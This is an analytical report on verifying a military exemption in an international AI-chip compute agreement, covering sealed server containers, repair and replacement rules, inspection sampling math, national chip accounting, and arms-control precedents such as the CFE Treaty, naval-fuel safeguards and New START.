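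The main proposal in these studies is a hardware verification facility. Both sides inspect and secure the building, and their engineers then test the hardware there together. A server leaves only when both sides have signed for it. The exits would need guarding, much as inspectors once guarded the exits of missile plants. The facility could also house the laboratories that certify the cap, so the hardware would make one fewer journey.

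### Sealed containers

The servers now go to a site whose location the Verifier may not know. If that location is the army's main secret, a single visit would reveal it, even though Harack and colleagues believe a person walking through a data center would learn little beyond its layout, equipment and connections.

One proposal for such cases is a data center inside a standard shipping container. Both sides would inspect the hardware in the joint facility and seal it in, and the army could then take the container anywhere. Containers are common and easy to move, and they need no rare infrastructure that would give away their position. Sensors and cryptographic keys inside would keep reporting that the hardware was intact, through a network the army runs to hide where the signals come from. If a container stopped reporting for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring it back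 for reinspection.

Harack and colleagues designed the container to show that military chips obeyed rules on their use. A defense exemption requires showing only that the hardware is unchanged, which is a simpler task and makes some of the three problems they describe easier to solve.

Reports from the tamper sensors may reveal a container's location. The sensors can also pick up sounds and electromagnetic signals from outside, and a rival could estimate the container's position from the timing of a disturbance. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors and software that analyzes the readings without disclosing them. They expect none of these to be perfect.

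An exempted pool could avoid live reports if each container recorded its own condition for inspectors to read when it came back. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are switched on and off, which would fit this well because someone who wants to tamper with a chip will often need to switch it off first. But if containers came back once a year, the army could open one the day after it left and use whatever it had put inside for nearly a year before anyone found out.

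Maintenance is also a problem, since nobody may touch the hardware between inspections. A failed part either stays broken or requires a trip to the joint facility, with lost computing time and another full check.

Militaries may accept only limited agreements. Harack and colleagues doubt that a military would allow detailed records of all its computations. They suggest that less specific data could still be useful, or that states might use the containers only to run finished models and train new ones in large data centers at known locations. An exemption avoids most of this dispute because nobody asks what the chips compute. The military would still have to depend on machines that a rival had examined and that its own technicians were not allowed to open, though in a war they would probably open them anyway.

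Harack and colleagues say the proposal is "highly speculative" until someone does further work on it. Even a container that worked would help only with correctness, because it would provide no evidence about chips kept elsewhere.

### Repair, replacement and disposal

Most other handovers happen once in a chip's life, in places that inspectors can enter. Repairs continue at the secret site and give technicians a legitimate reason to open the machines. If 2 percent of the pool's 100,000 chips fail each year, the military needs 2,000 replacements a year. A state that wanted to install 1,000 H100s would have to cheat in only half of one year's repairs.

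Harack and colleagues discuss repairs to pods, groups of dozens or hundreds of chips that work together. Operators want to replace failed parts quickly, but each repair puts the verification at risk unless one of the Verifier's inspectors watches. They don't say how much this would slow the work. In the invented pool of 40 sites, each site would need about one repair a week. An inspector would have to visit each site about that often, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption.

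Technicians could instead bring the whole server to the joint facility and swap the chip under supervision there. With eight chips to a server, 2,000 failures a year would send about 167 servers to the facility each month. If each server was away for a month, roughly 1,300 chips would be out of service at any time, or 1.3 percent of the pool. An army could tolerate that loss, but it might object more to the regular traffic, because a rival could follow the trucks back to the sites.

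Spare capacity would reduce the traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest planning for some failures and running the computers without the broken parts. If 2 percent of chips fail each year, a container that must still have 500 working chips after four years needs about 542 at the start. The whole pool would need about 8,400 extra chips. These spares are capped and pass the same checks as the rest, so they add no new way to cheat, though they would count toward any ceiling on the size of the pool. Spare chips don't help when a pump or power supply fails and someone has to open the container to fix it.

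A simpler remedy, which needs no inspector at the secret site, is to issue a new chip only when the army returns the failed one. Aarne and Petrie already propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and this rule would make that a condition of getting a replacement. It would work well for uncapped chips in civilian data centers, where an owner might report a working chip as broken and keep it, but it does much less for the defense pool, where the worry is what technicians put in the empty slot. The army could return the failed chip, collect a certified replacement, leave it unused and install an uncapped H100 instead.

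The return rule would be more useful if it applied to whole sealed servers. When a chip failed, technicians at the secret site would swap the server for another that both sides had already sealed. They could do this in minutes, without opening either one. The joint facility would check the seal on the returned server and repair it under supervision. Since a server that never failed would never come back, the Verifier should also be able to recall a few at random. The replacement chips have to come from the same randomly assigned stock as the originals, because otherwise the state could save its prepared batch for repairs.

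An army may prefer to destroy retired chips that have processed secrets itself, and refuse to hand them over. The Verifier can accept this as long as the chips are capped, but it should cancel each chip's identity and key in the registry so that nobody can use them to pass off an uncapped chip as a certified one. If an owner reports that a large number of chips are lost or damaged beyond recognition, Shavit would have the Verifier or an international consortium investigate whether the owner is lying.

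## Calculations of what inspections and chip accounts can detect

Suppose 1,000 H100s have got past the seals and repair rules and are now in the military's racks under the identities of capped chips. Inspectors can pick chips at random from the declared inventory, have the military bring them to the joint facility and test them there. The number of chips they need to test can be calculated with elementary probability, and depends heavily on how many uncapped chips they are looking for. Detecting chips left out of the inventory takes a different calculation, closer to bookkeeping.

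### Drawing chips from the declared inventory

Suppose inspectors draw three chips at random from a pool of ten, two of which are uncapped. The first chip is capped with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is capped with probability 7/9, and if both are, the third is capped with probability 6/8. The inspectors therefore miss both uncapped chips with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47 percent, and find at least one with probability 53 percent.

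For a pool of *N* chips with *d* uncapped ones among them, the same multiplication gives the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When the sample is a small part of the pool, taking out one chip hardly changes the odds for the next, and a simpler formula is close enough:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ.

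In the ten-chip example this gives 49 percent instead of 53. The table applies the exact formula to the pool of 100,000 chips and rounds the results. Its last column is for a test that often fails to recognize an uncapped chip.

| Uncapped chips in the pool | Tests for a 50% chance of finding one | Tests for 90% | Tests for 95% | Tests for 95% if each test recognizes an uncapped chip half the time |
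|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 690 | 2,280 | 2,950 | 5,900 |
| 16 | 4,240 | 13,400 | 17,100 | 34,100 |

Finding a batch of 1,000 uncapped chips takes little work, but finding a batch of 16 is close to a full inspection. It requires testing 17,100 randomly chosen chips, which, at eight chips to a server, would come from about 9,700 of the pool's 12,500 servers. The simpler formula is less accurate here because the sample is a sixth of the pool, and it gives 18,700 tests, nearly a tenth too many.

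The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its samples with a shortcut that stays accurate for large samples. If inspectors test a share n/N of the pool, each uncapped chip escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all *d* of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β, the risk of failure that the inspectors will accept, gives

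n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

In the nuclear version, *d* is the number of containers a cheat would have to falsify to collect a given amount of material, so inspectors calculate it by dividing that amount by what one container holds. The same division applies to chips. If the Verifier wants to catch 16 H100-equivalents and the newest uncapped chips are each worth two H100s, the state needs only eight of them. With fewer chips to find, the Verifier must increase its sample from 17,100 to about 31,200.

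As a rule of thumb, when the sample is a small part of the pool, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one uncapped chip if they can expect one in their sample on average, and a 95 percent chance if they can expect three. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices have been altered, the sample would include one of them on average, so testers would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote labels this figure the probability that testers sample none of the altered devices, which is actually 37 percent.) To raise that chance to 95 percent, testers would have to examine three devices in every 1,000.

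Under this rule, the number of tests grows with the size of the pool. Detecting the presence of 1,000 uncapped chips takes 300 tests in a pool of 100,000 chips, but about 15,000 in a pool of 5 million. For 10,000 uncapped chips in a hypothetical population of 2.5 billion, inspectors would need about 750,000 tests. A separate, fairly small military pool is therefore easier to sample than a whole country's hardware.

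### Weak tests, clusters and swaps

All these figures assume that inspectors recognize an uncapped chip whenever they test one. The IAEA multiplies the probability of selecting a false item by the probability of identifying it once selected. If a speed test detects an H100 only half the time, inspectors have to double the sample, as the table's last column shows. At that rate, even if inspectors tested every chip once, they would miss all four uncapped chips in a pool about 6 percent of the time.

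Doubling the sample helps if tests fail at random, as when an instrument gives noisy readings. It doesn't help if every disguised H100 slows down whenever someone measures its speed, because every test then fails for the same reason. Inspectors would then need a better test, such as taking a few chips apart and scanning their circuits, and a hundred of these careful examinations could reveal more than 10,000 speed tests.

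False alarms are less of a problem. If the test wrongly flags one capped chip in 100, a sample of 300 chips from an honest army will produce at least one false alarm 95 percent of the time. But inspectors still have the flagged chip and can retest it with a slower, more reliable method.

Where the army puts the uncapped chips affects the chance of detection only if inspectors choose sites before they choose chips. If the army has gathered its 1,000 H100s at one of the 40 sites, inspectors who pick four sites at random and test all 10,000 chips there have a 10 percent chance of finding any. They would have to visit 38 sites to reach 95 percent. If they instead draw 300 chips at random from the whole inventory, they have a 95 percent chance wherever the H100s are, and the Verifier does not need to know any locations.

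The test depends on the army delivering the chips that are actually in use. If the Verifier draws an identity that a disguised H100 is using, the army can pass by delivering the genuine capped chip, which it has kept in a warehouse. The IAEA describes a similar concealment method, in which a state borrows nuclear material from another facility during an inspection. The calculation can allow for swaps in the same way as for weak tests. An army that could swap nine out of ten of the H100s drawn would raise the required sample from 300 to about 3,000, and one that could swap them all would never fail. Sealed servers and short delivery deadlines therefore improve detection more than a larger sample does.

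For H100s that are not in the inventory, *d* is zero, and inspectors have no chance of finding one however many chips they test. A state that expects 300 tests to expose 1,000 disguised chips therefore has good reason to leave them out of the inventory instead. Once sampling is good enough to make disguise unattractive, further tests of the declared pool add little, and the Verifier would do better to work on the national account.

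### Balancing the account

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of checking whether anything has left a facility's books. They take the stock at the start of a period, add everything that came in, subtract everything that went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". For chips, it would be

missing chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction − declared closing stock.

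Suppose a country begins the year with 1 million uncapped chips in civilian data centers. During the year it makes 200,000, imports 100,000, exports 50,000, and destroys 20,000 in front of inspectors. The books should show 1,230,000 chips at the end of the year. If the operators declare 1,229,000 and inspectors confirm that figure, 1,000 chips are missing.

The IAEA distinguishes between items that inspectors can count and material that operators have to measure. If a facility handles separate items, the account should balance exactly, and someone should investigate any difference as a sign of a problem, though perhaps just a clerical mistake. When a plant processes material in bulk, such as plutonium in solution, the agency expects a difference because every measurement has some error.

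Chips are separate items, which gives the Verifier a great advantage. Once a registry lists every chip, inspectors can identify each of the 1,000 missing chips and ask its last registered holder where it went. Even a single missing chip would show up in a list of 5 million. But the Verifier has to estimate the opening stock of chips made before anyone kept such a list. Until the registry is complete, the national account is therefore uncertain, more like a measurement of the plutonium in a tank than a count of numbered boxes.

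The two kinds of account are open to different kinds of cheating. A cheat can remove or replace something without changing the records, which inspectors can discover by checking the container or chip against its record. Disguised H100s in the defense pool are an example. Or a cheat can remove some material, change the records to show the smaller amount that remains, and hope that inspectors attribute the gap in the balance to measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). A state that left 1,000 H100s out of its baseline declaration would similarly be relying on the Verifier having too rough an estimate of the total to notice.

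A state could also adjust the balance afterward by falsely reporting chips as scrapped. The IAEA warns that nuclear operators can use unverified entries for discards and losses to bring the unexplained difference to whatever figure they want. Requiring a certificate for each destroyed chip prevents such false reports, but only for chips that were already recorded.

### What a 2 percent error can hide

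Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Verifier estimates the Prover's territory should contain 5 million uncapped chips, with a standard error of 2 percent, or 100,000 chips. The estimate is uncertain because factories differ in the share of chips that come out working, and because records of older chips have gaps. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true number lies within 100,000 of the estimate about two times in three. One standard error is as large as the whole defense pool, and each of those 100,000 chips could be an H100, which is about four times as fast as a capped chip.

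The Verifier must decide how large a gap between its estimate and the Prover's declaration should count as an alarm. If it is willing to accuse an honest state one time in 20, it sets the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 164,500 chips. A state that hid exactly 164,500 chips would set off the alarm only half the time, since the error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the number of hidden chips has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

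(1.645 + 1.645) × 100,000 = 329,000.

At the rate used in earlier examples, 329,000 H100s working together would need less than an hour to complete the training run that the draft treaty prohibits. If a state hid only 1,000, the probability of an alarm would be 5.1 percent, compared with 5.0 percent if it hid none, so the Verifier would learn practically nothing about those 1,000 chips from whether the alarm went off. Even if the estimate and the declaration agreed exactly, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident only that the state had hidden fewer than 164,500.

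The factor of 3.29 comes from nuclear accounting. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites an estimate that a large Japanese plutonium plant with a 1 percent measurement error would have to lose 246 kilograms in a year before inspectors could reliably detect the loss. That is more than 30 times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

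Lyman thought inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as travelers do at airports, in return for a better chance of catching a real diversion. That would help only a little with the chip account. If the Verifier raised the alarm whenever its estimate exceeded the declaration, it would accuse an honest state half the time, and the gap would still have to be 164,500 for a 95 percent chance of detection. If it accused an honest state only one time in 100, the gap would have to be about 397,000. False alarms would also do more harm here than at an airport, because inspectors have no suspect chip to retest and an honest Prover cannot easily show that it has no hidden chips.

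A more accurate total would help more. To reliably detect 1,000 missing chips out of 5 million, the Verifier would have to know the total with a standard error of no more than about 300 chips, or 0.006 percent. The IAEA's expected error in balancing nuclear material accounts is 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants, the lowest figure it gives for any type of plant, and 1 percent at plutonium reprocessing plants. Even with an error of 0.2 percent, the Verifier could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 32,900 chips.

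Suppose the estimate of the old stock has a standard error of 80,000 chips and the estimate of later production has a standard error of 60,000. If the two errors are independent, the total standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 100,000. Better factory monitoring that halved the production error would reduce the total only to about 85,000, because the larger error from the old stock would remain. Negotiators who find factories easier to discuss than past purchases could therefore spend years reducing the smaller error.

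Splitting the account can help as well. It could be divided into 50 separate accounts, perhaps by chip model and buyer, each covering 100,000 chips with an error of 2,000. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the error in the total is only about 14,000. But if all 50 accounts rely on the same wrong assumption about how many chips factories produced, the errors are all in the same direction and the total error is again 100,000. Repeating the calculation every year wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would use the same assumption each time.

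An upper bound on a plant's chip production can at least rule out the largest frauds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate this bound from the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on wafers. If a plant's machines could have made at most 1.2 million chips and its books show 1 million, it cannot have made more than 200,000 in secret, which is still twice the size of the defense pool.

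The most useful step would be to replace estimates with lists. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries, and expect it to reach very high coverage relatively easily. That may not be enough, because a census that found 99 percent of 5 million chips would still miss 50,000. To miss only 1,000, it would have to find 99.98 percent. But lists would reduce the number of chips the Verifier has to estimate. If makers could supply an identity number for 4.5 million of the chips and inspectors could match each number to a chip, the 2 percent error would apply only to the other 500,000. The standard error would fall to 10,000 chips, and the smallest gap the Verifier could reliably detect would fall from 329,000 chips to 32,900.

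### How many hidden chips matter

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for production losses. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The physics of bombs roughly determines these amounts, but negotiators would have to choose the threshold for chips, and published proposals differ by a factor of several thousand.

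Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents. They chose it partly because a prohibited training run on so few chips would be impractically slow, and partly because few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI hardware. They also considered what inspectors could find. They write that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even so, they say the limit might have to fall to eight.

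Because this limit applies to each cluster, a country could lawfully have many small groups of unmonitored chips. A defense exemption that allowed no uncapped chips in the pool would be stricter, and inspectors would then have to be able to find a total of 16 among 100,000.

Other authors consider larger numbers. Baker's inspection system is meant to detect "very large numbers" of secret or altered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* asks whether monitoring should start at data centers with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and concludes that nobody can settle this yet. It explains that the size of each site is a poor guide because, if training across distant sites becomes practical, a state could combine 100,000 chips from 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and the higher cost would not deter it.

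The number also depends on how quickly inspectors can act. Sixteen H100s would take two years to finish the prohibited training run, so an annual sample might catch them first, but 1,000 would finish in 12 days, probably long before the sample found them. The IAEA similarly takes into account how fast a state could turn each material into weapon parts when it sets inspection deadlines. For plutonium metal, that would take days.

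In the declared pool, using more uncapped chips makes a cheat easier to find but shortens the training run by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. A run on 16 chips takes two years, while 1,000 chips are 60 times easier to find but finish in one-sixtieth of the time. Both runs take about 32 chip-years. If inspectors draw chips at random throughout the year, they need roughly 9,300 tests a year, or about 25 a day, for a 95 percent chance of catching an uncapped chip before the run ends, and the same holds for any number of chips between 16 and 1,000. This assumes that the tests work, that the army cannot swap chips, and that the chips stay in the pool while they train. Under those conditions, the parties could agree on an amount of computation instead of a significant number of chips.

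That amount will fall if algorithms keep improving. At threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today will take about 1,100 in two years. Over eight years, which is a long time to extrapolate, 100,000 chips would shrink to 15, so the difference between worrying about 100,000 chips and worrying about 16 is about eight years of algorithmic progress. Inspectors would need to run about 75 tests a day after one year and 230 after two, up from 25. At 230 a day, they would be testing the equivalent of most of the pool every year. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research partly to stop this decline in the number of chips needed.

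Aarne and Petrie doubt that the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead and could use their lead to build defenses against what smaller groups can do. On this view, an agreement needs to govern the most advanced systems of the day, and a hidden stock that was too small to compete last year is still too small. The argument is fairly persuasive if a rival fears losing a military advantage. It is much less persuasive for Scher and colleagues, who fear that any system reaching a certain capability would be catastrophic, even if someone else had a better one.

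The parties may need separate detection thresholds for the pool and for the country. Inside the pool, regular tests could enforce a limit as low as 100 chips, or even 16 if the army tolerated the traffic. Outside it, a 2 percent error in the national total would prevent reliable detection of even 100,000 chips. Production and sales totals therefore could not support a treaty commitment to detect 16 hidden chips anywhere in the country.

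## The treaty record on exempted and pre-existing stocks

States have exempted military forces from arms control before, and they have had to deal with weapons made before a treaty existed. No earlier case fully matches a defense exemption for chips, but unlike the calculations, each shows how governments behaved when an exemption or an old stock gave them leeway.

### Tanks beyond the Urals

On November 19, 1990, 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces in that area, along with set numbers of aircraft and helicopters, according to the encyclopedia entry *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*. Weapons east of the Urals were exempt, so the Soviet Union did not have to declare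 them, show them to inspectors or destroy any.

The Soviet Union used this boundary before it signed the treaty. Its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) reports that the army moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the signing. Of these 57,300 weapons, 20,800 went to units in the east, 29,500 went into storage, and the other 7,000, all artillery, were used for replacement and repair. The move was legal because no state had yet signed the treaty, and part of it resulted from the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe.

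Other governments noticed by comparing two sets of Soviet figures. According to the Federation of American Scientists' online history of the treaty, delegates collected each other's data books in Vienna the day before the signing. The Soviet figures were far below those Moscow had given in July 1988, and US officials told President George H. W. Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 weapons were unaccounted for. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had sent weapons east and had destroyed, exported or converted others, and that their foreign minister had given Washington the numbers in an October letter. In January 1991 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the gap to 2,000 or 3,000, and the issue stopped holding up the treaty.

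That remaining gap was about 3 or 4 percent of the weapons the Soviet Union had declared, and some of it may have been American error. It persisted even though tanks and guns are large and US satellites had been photographing them for decades. If the Verifier's estimate of 5 million uncapped chips differed from a declaration by the same share, 140,000 to 210,000 chips would be in dispute.

The move also reduced what the treaty could achieve. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that US officials now expected states to destroy or convert about 50,000 weapons instead of 100,000. Inspections fell too, because each state's quota depended on how many of its units and depots held treaty-limited weapons. The Soviet total of such units and depots dropped from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, since units that had given up their heavy weapons no longer counted. A chip agreement could avoid this by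 fixing the number of inspections in advance, regardless of how many sites a state declares.

The two sides settled the matter in June 1991 with a political pledge by the Soviet Union to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the number it had moved, by the end of 1995. It also promised to say where the stored weapons were, and not to store them in complete sets that a returning division could pick up. A similar promise for chips would keep stored processors away from the servers and network equipment they need. Foreign inspectors got no right to visit, but the Soviet Union had to provide "sufficient visible evidence" of destruction. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that this meant evidence visible to satellites or observation aircraft.

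Russia, which inherited the pledge, was slow to carry it out. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko said the work cost too much and asked for three more years. According to FAS, he added that weather and neglect had already made the weapons useless. In 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to display tanks and armored vehicles left outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, and to let experts examine them before they were scrapped.

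Almost none of this would work for chips. Moving 57,300 heavy weapons took nearly two years and many trains, whereas 1,000 H100s fit in a truck. Satellites cannot watch someone destroy a chip, and chips kept in a dry warehouse do not rust. The timing of the Soviet move is the more useful precedent. If a baseline declaration covers only what a state holds on the day an agreement takes effect, the state has a strong incentive to move chips beforehand. Negotiators could choose a baseline date that precedes the talks and require records of every transfer since then.

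### Divisions that joined the navy

The data books also revealed that the Soviet high command had put three army divisions under naval command and created a new coastal defense force. This was a smaller move, but it caused a much worse quarrel. The high command argued that these units' weapons no longer counted because the treaty did not cover naval forces. It also argued that the armored vehicles guarding the nuclear missiles of its Strategic Rocket Forces did not count.

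| Soviet force | Tanks | Armored vehicles | Artillery | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Keeps its weapons, but the state cuts an equal number |
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 | Same |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Exempt up to this number, personnel carriers only |

The Soviet Union had listed the units itself, so nobody had to find these weapons. The dispute was over the counting rule. In December 1990, Soviet defense minister Marshal Dmitriy Yazov told American negotiator R. James Woolsey that the naval weapons might belong in some future naval treaty. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this "over my dead body", according to FAS. In February 1991 the US government refused to send the treaty to the Senate. Three months later General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, flew to Washington. President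 Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered him not to come home without a solution, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

The solution let both sides keep their legal positions. In the legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union kept the 3,738 naval weapons but agreed to offset them with equal cuts. It opened the naval units to challenge inspections, which other states can demand at short notice. It also accepted that all such weapons on land in the treaty area would count toward the treaty's limits, whichever organization held them, apart from listed exceptions. A rule that covers chips regardless of who owns them would close the same loophole.

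The exemption for the Strategic Rocket Forces is probably the nearest historical match to an exempted defense pool. The United States accepted it partly because it worried about the security of nuclear materials if the Soviet Union became unstable. The force could hold 1,701 armored personnel carriers outside the treaty's limits, but no tanks or artillery, so the exemption covered only hardware of limited capability. Unlike tanks and personnel carriers, which are easy to tell apart by sight, capped and uncapped chips may look identical.

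The settlement also let the Soviet Union make up part of the naval total by converting 753 personnel carriers into a version that the treaty did not limit, much like capping a chip. Workers removed the seats from one side and welded in ammunition racks. A workshop could presumably have taken the racks out again, but only one vehicle at a time and at some risk that an inspector would see. If firmware alone set a chip's cap, the owner could uncap thousands of chips at once without changing their appearance.

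### Fuel for naval reactors

Nuclear safeguards contain an exemption for military material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to make nuclear weapons but lets them power submarines with nuclear reactors. IAEA inspectors cannot easily track the reactor fuel because it serves a military activity and the submarines may spend long periods at sea (Alaska Native News, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, 2026).

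Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement sets out how a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military use. The state first tells the agency that the military activity is permitted and that none of the material will go into nuclear explosives. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on when safeguards will stop. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reports. It has no authority over the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

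An army might want the same terms for its chips, under which it would declare a total and a description but receive no visits from inspectors. But paragraph 14 sets a condition on how the state uses the material, and suspends the ordinary checks that would show whether the state meets it. The defense bargain is easier to verify in that respect, because inspectors can test the hardware before the army takes it.

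No state has yet completed a paragraph 14 arrangement. Australia is the furthest along, because Britain and the United States are helping it acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under the 2021 AUKUS pact. In June 2026 the three governments told the IAEA's board that talks were continuing on how to divide the program into accounting areas and how to inspect its new sites, according to the Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). IAEA inspectors had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. The governments said the agency would be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that Australia had diverted no declared material, but the text of the arrangement is still unfinished.

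Brazil relies on a similar provision, Article 13 of its safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Argentine-Brazilian agency. In a statement to a treaty review conference, Brazil (2026) said that it had been consulting both agencies since 2022 on special procedures that should let the IAEA confirm, without exposing secrets about the submarine, that no nuclear material has been diverted. The talks had sped up by November 2025, and inspectors were regularly checking the design of the facilities, according to the Japanese Mission in Vienna's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025).

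The Brazilian submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. This resembles a cap, and the IAEA treats it as a partial protection. Baker lists the agency's threshold for a significant quantity of uranium-235 as 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, compared with 25 in highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium still counts because a state with enrichment equipment can enrich it further. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and Australia will receive the same kind of fuel inside welded reactor units.

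States also disagree about who approves an exemption. On November 18, 2026, China's ambassador told the IAEA's board that all member states should decide how the agency monitors fuel for South Korea's planned submarines. The United States replied that the agency already had authority to negotiate such arrangements. South Korea's foreign ministry said the next day that the agency had judged its cooperation favorably (Jung 2026, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*). China has an obvious interest in slowing these submarines, and the United States in seeing them built. Any agreement on chips should therefore settle who approves an exemption, and by what vote, before a state applies for one.

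Naval fuel is much easier to track than chips. Australia will have eight nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors will never need refueling. Inspectors can check each welded reactor unit when it arrives and again decades later, and anyone who cut it open in between would have to handle intensely radioactive fuel. A technician with a screwdriver could do any of the thousands of repairs that a pool of 100,000 chips would need in its first few years.

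### Old stocks and the cutoff talks

Governments have argued about pre-existing stocks for more than 30 years in talks on a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, accepted a mandate drafted by the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon. The mandate called for a ban on production, and Shannon's report left delegations free to raise existing stocks later. This ambiguity allowed the conference to adopt the mandate but did not resolve the disagreement, and thirty years later the conference had still not held sustained negotiations.

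Pakistan, the most persistent objector, argues that a ban on new production alone would permanently preserve the advantage of states with larger stocks, especially India. India and most of the recognized nuclear powers want the treaty to cover only future production. A state with few uncapped chips could make Pakistan's complaint about an agreement that controlled only new chips, and a state with many could reply, as the nuclear powers do, that nobody would agree to open its military stocks.

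Even an honest owner may not know exactly how much it has. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find, out of 111.4 tonnes made or acquired since 1944. That 2.5 percent gap equaled about 350 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The department blamed measurement errors, material left in equipment and mistakes in old records, an explanation that a rival could not check from outside.

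A careful owner can count chips exactly, and chips lose their importance much faster than plutonium does. Half of any stock of weapons plutonium will remain after 24,000 years, but most AI chips last only a few years, so if a production cutoff worked, the existing stock would eventually wear out too. Hidden chips would be most dangerous in the first years of an agreement, while they still worked and were close to the best available, so negotiators would be taking a risk if they left existing chips out of the first agreement because they expected them to wear out.

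### Numbered missiles and a guarded gate

Under the START treaty of 1991 and New START, which replaced it in 2011, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) kept running lists of each other's long-range missiles and bombers. Each side told the other where these weapons were and when it destroyed any. New START gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, which inspectors could read and compare with the list. Inspectors used simple methods, mostly counting and measuring lengths. Baker notes that they visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence.

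New START allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, and the host then had an hour to stop missile movements there. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Under a chip agreement, the host could likewise declare its chips and stop moving them, and inspectors could then choose which to check. An hour's delay would be a bigger problem for chips, because a technician could carry several uncapped ones out of a building in that time, while very few missiles could be moved.

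The chip pool is also much larger than the stocks New START covered. The treaty limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, most of which stayed in service for decades. The invented pool has 100,000 chips, 125 times that limit. If the army replaced them every five years, and each new chip needed six registry entries from manufacture to destruction, the registry would receive about 120,000 entries a year. The two governments exchanged about 25,000 notifications in New START's first 12 years. Computers can easily handle 120,000 entries a year, but inspectors could check only a small share of them in person.

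The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Missile silos and submarine ports remained visible to satellites throughout. If inspections of a chip pool stopped for three years, the army could replace much of its hardware, and returning inspectors would need a new baseline declaration because the chain of custody would be broken.

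Portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything that passes through a site's controlled exits, began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and was still making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. Starting in 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits around the clock. They measured any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile, and they could X-ray missile canisters and have eight a year opened. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah.

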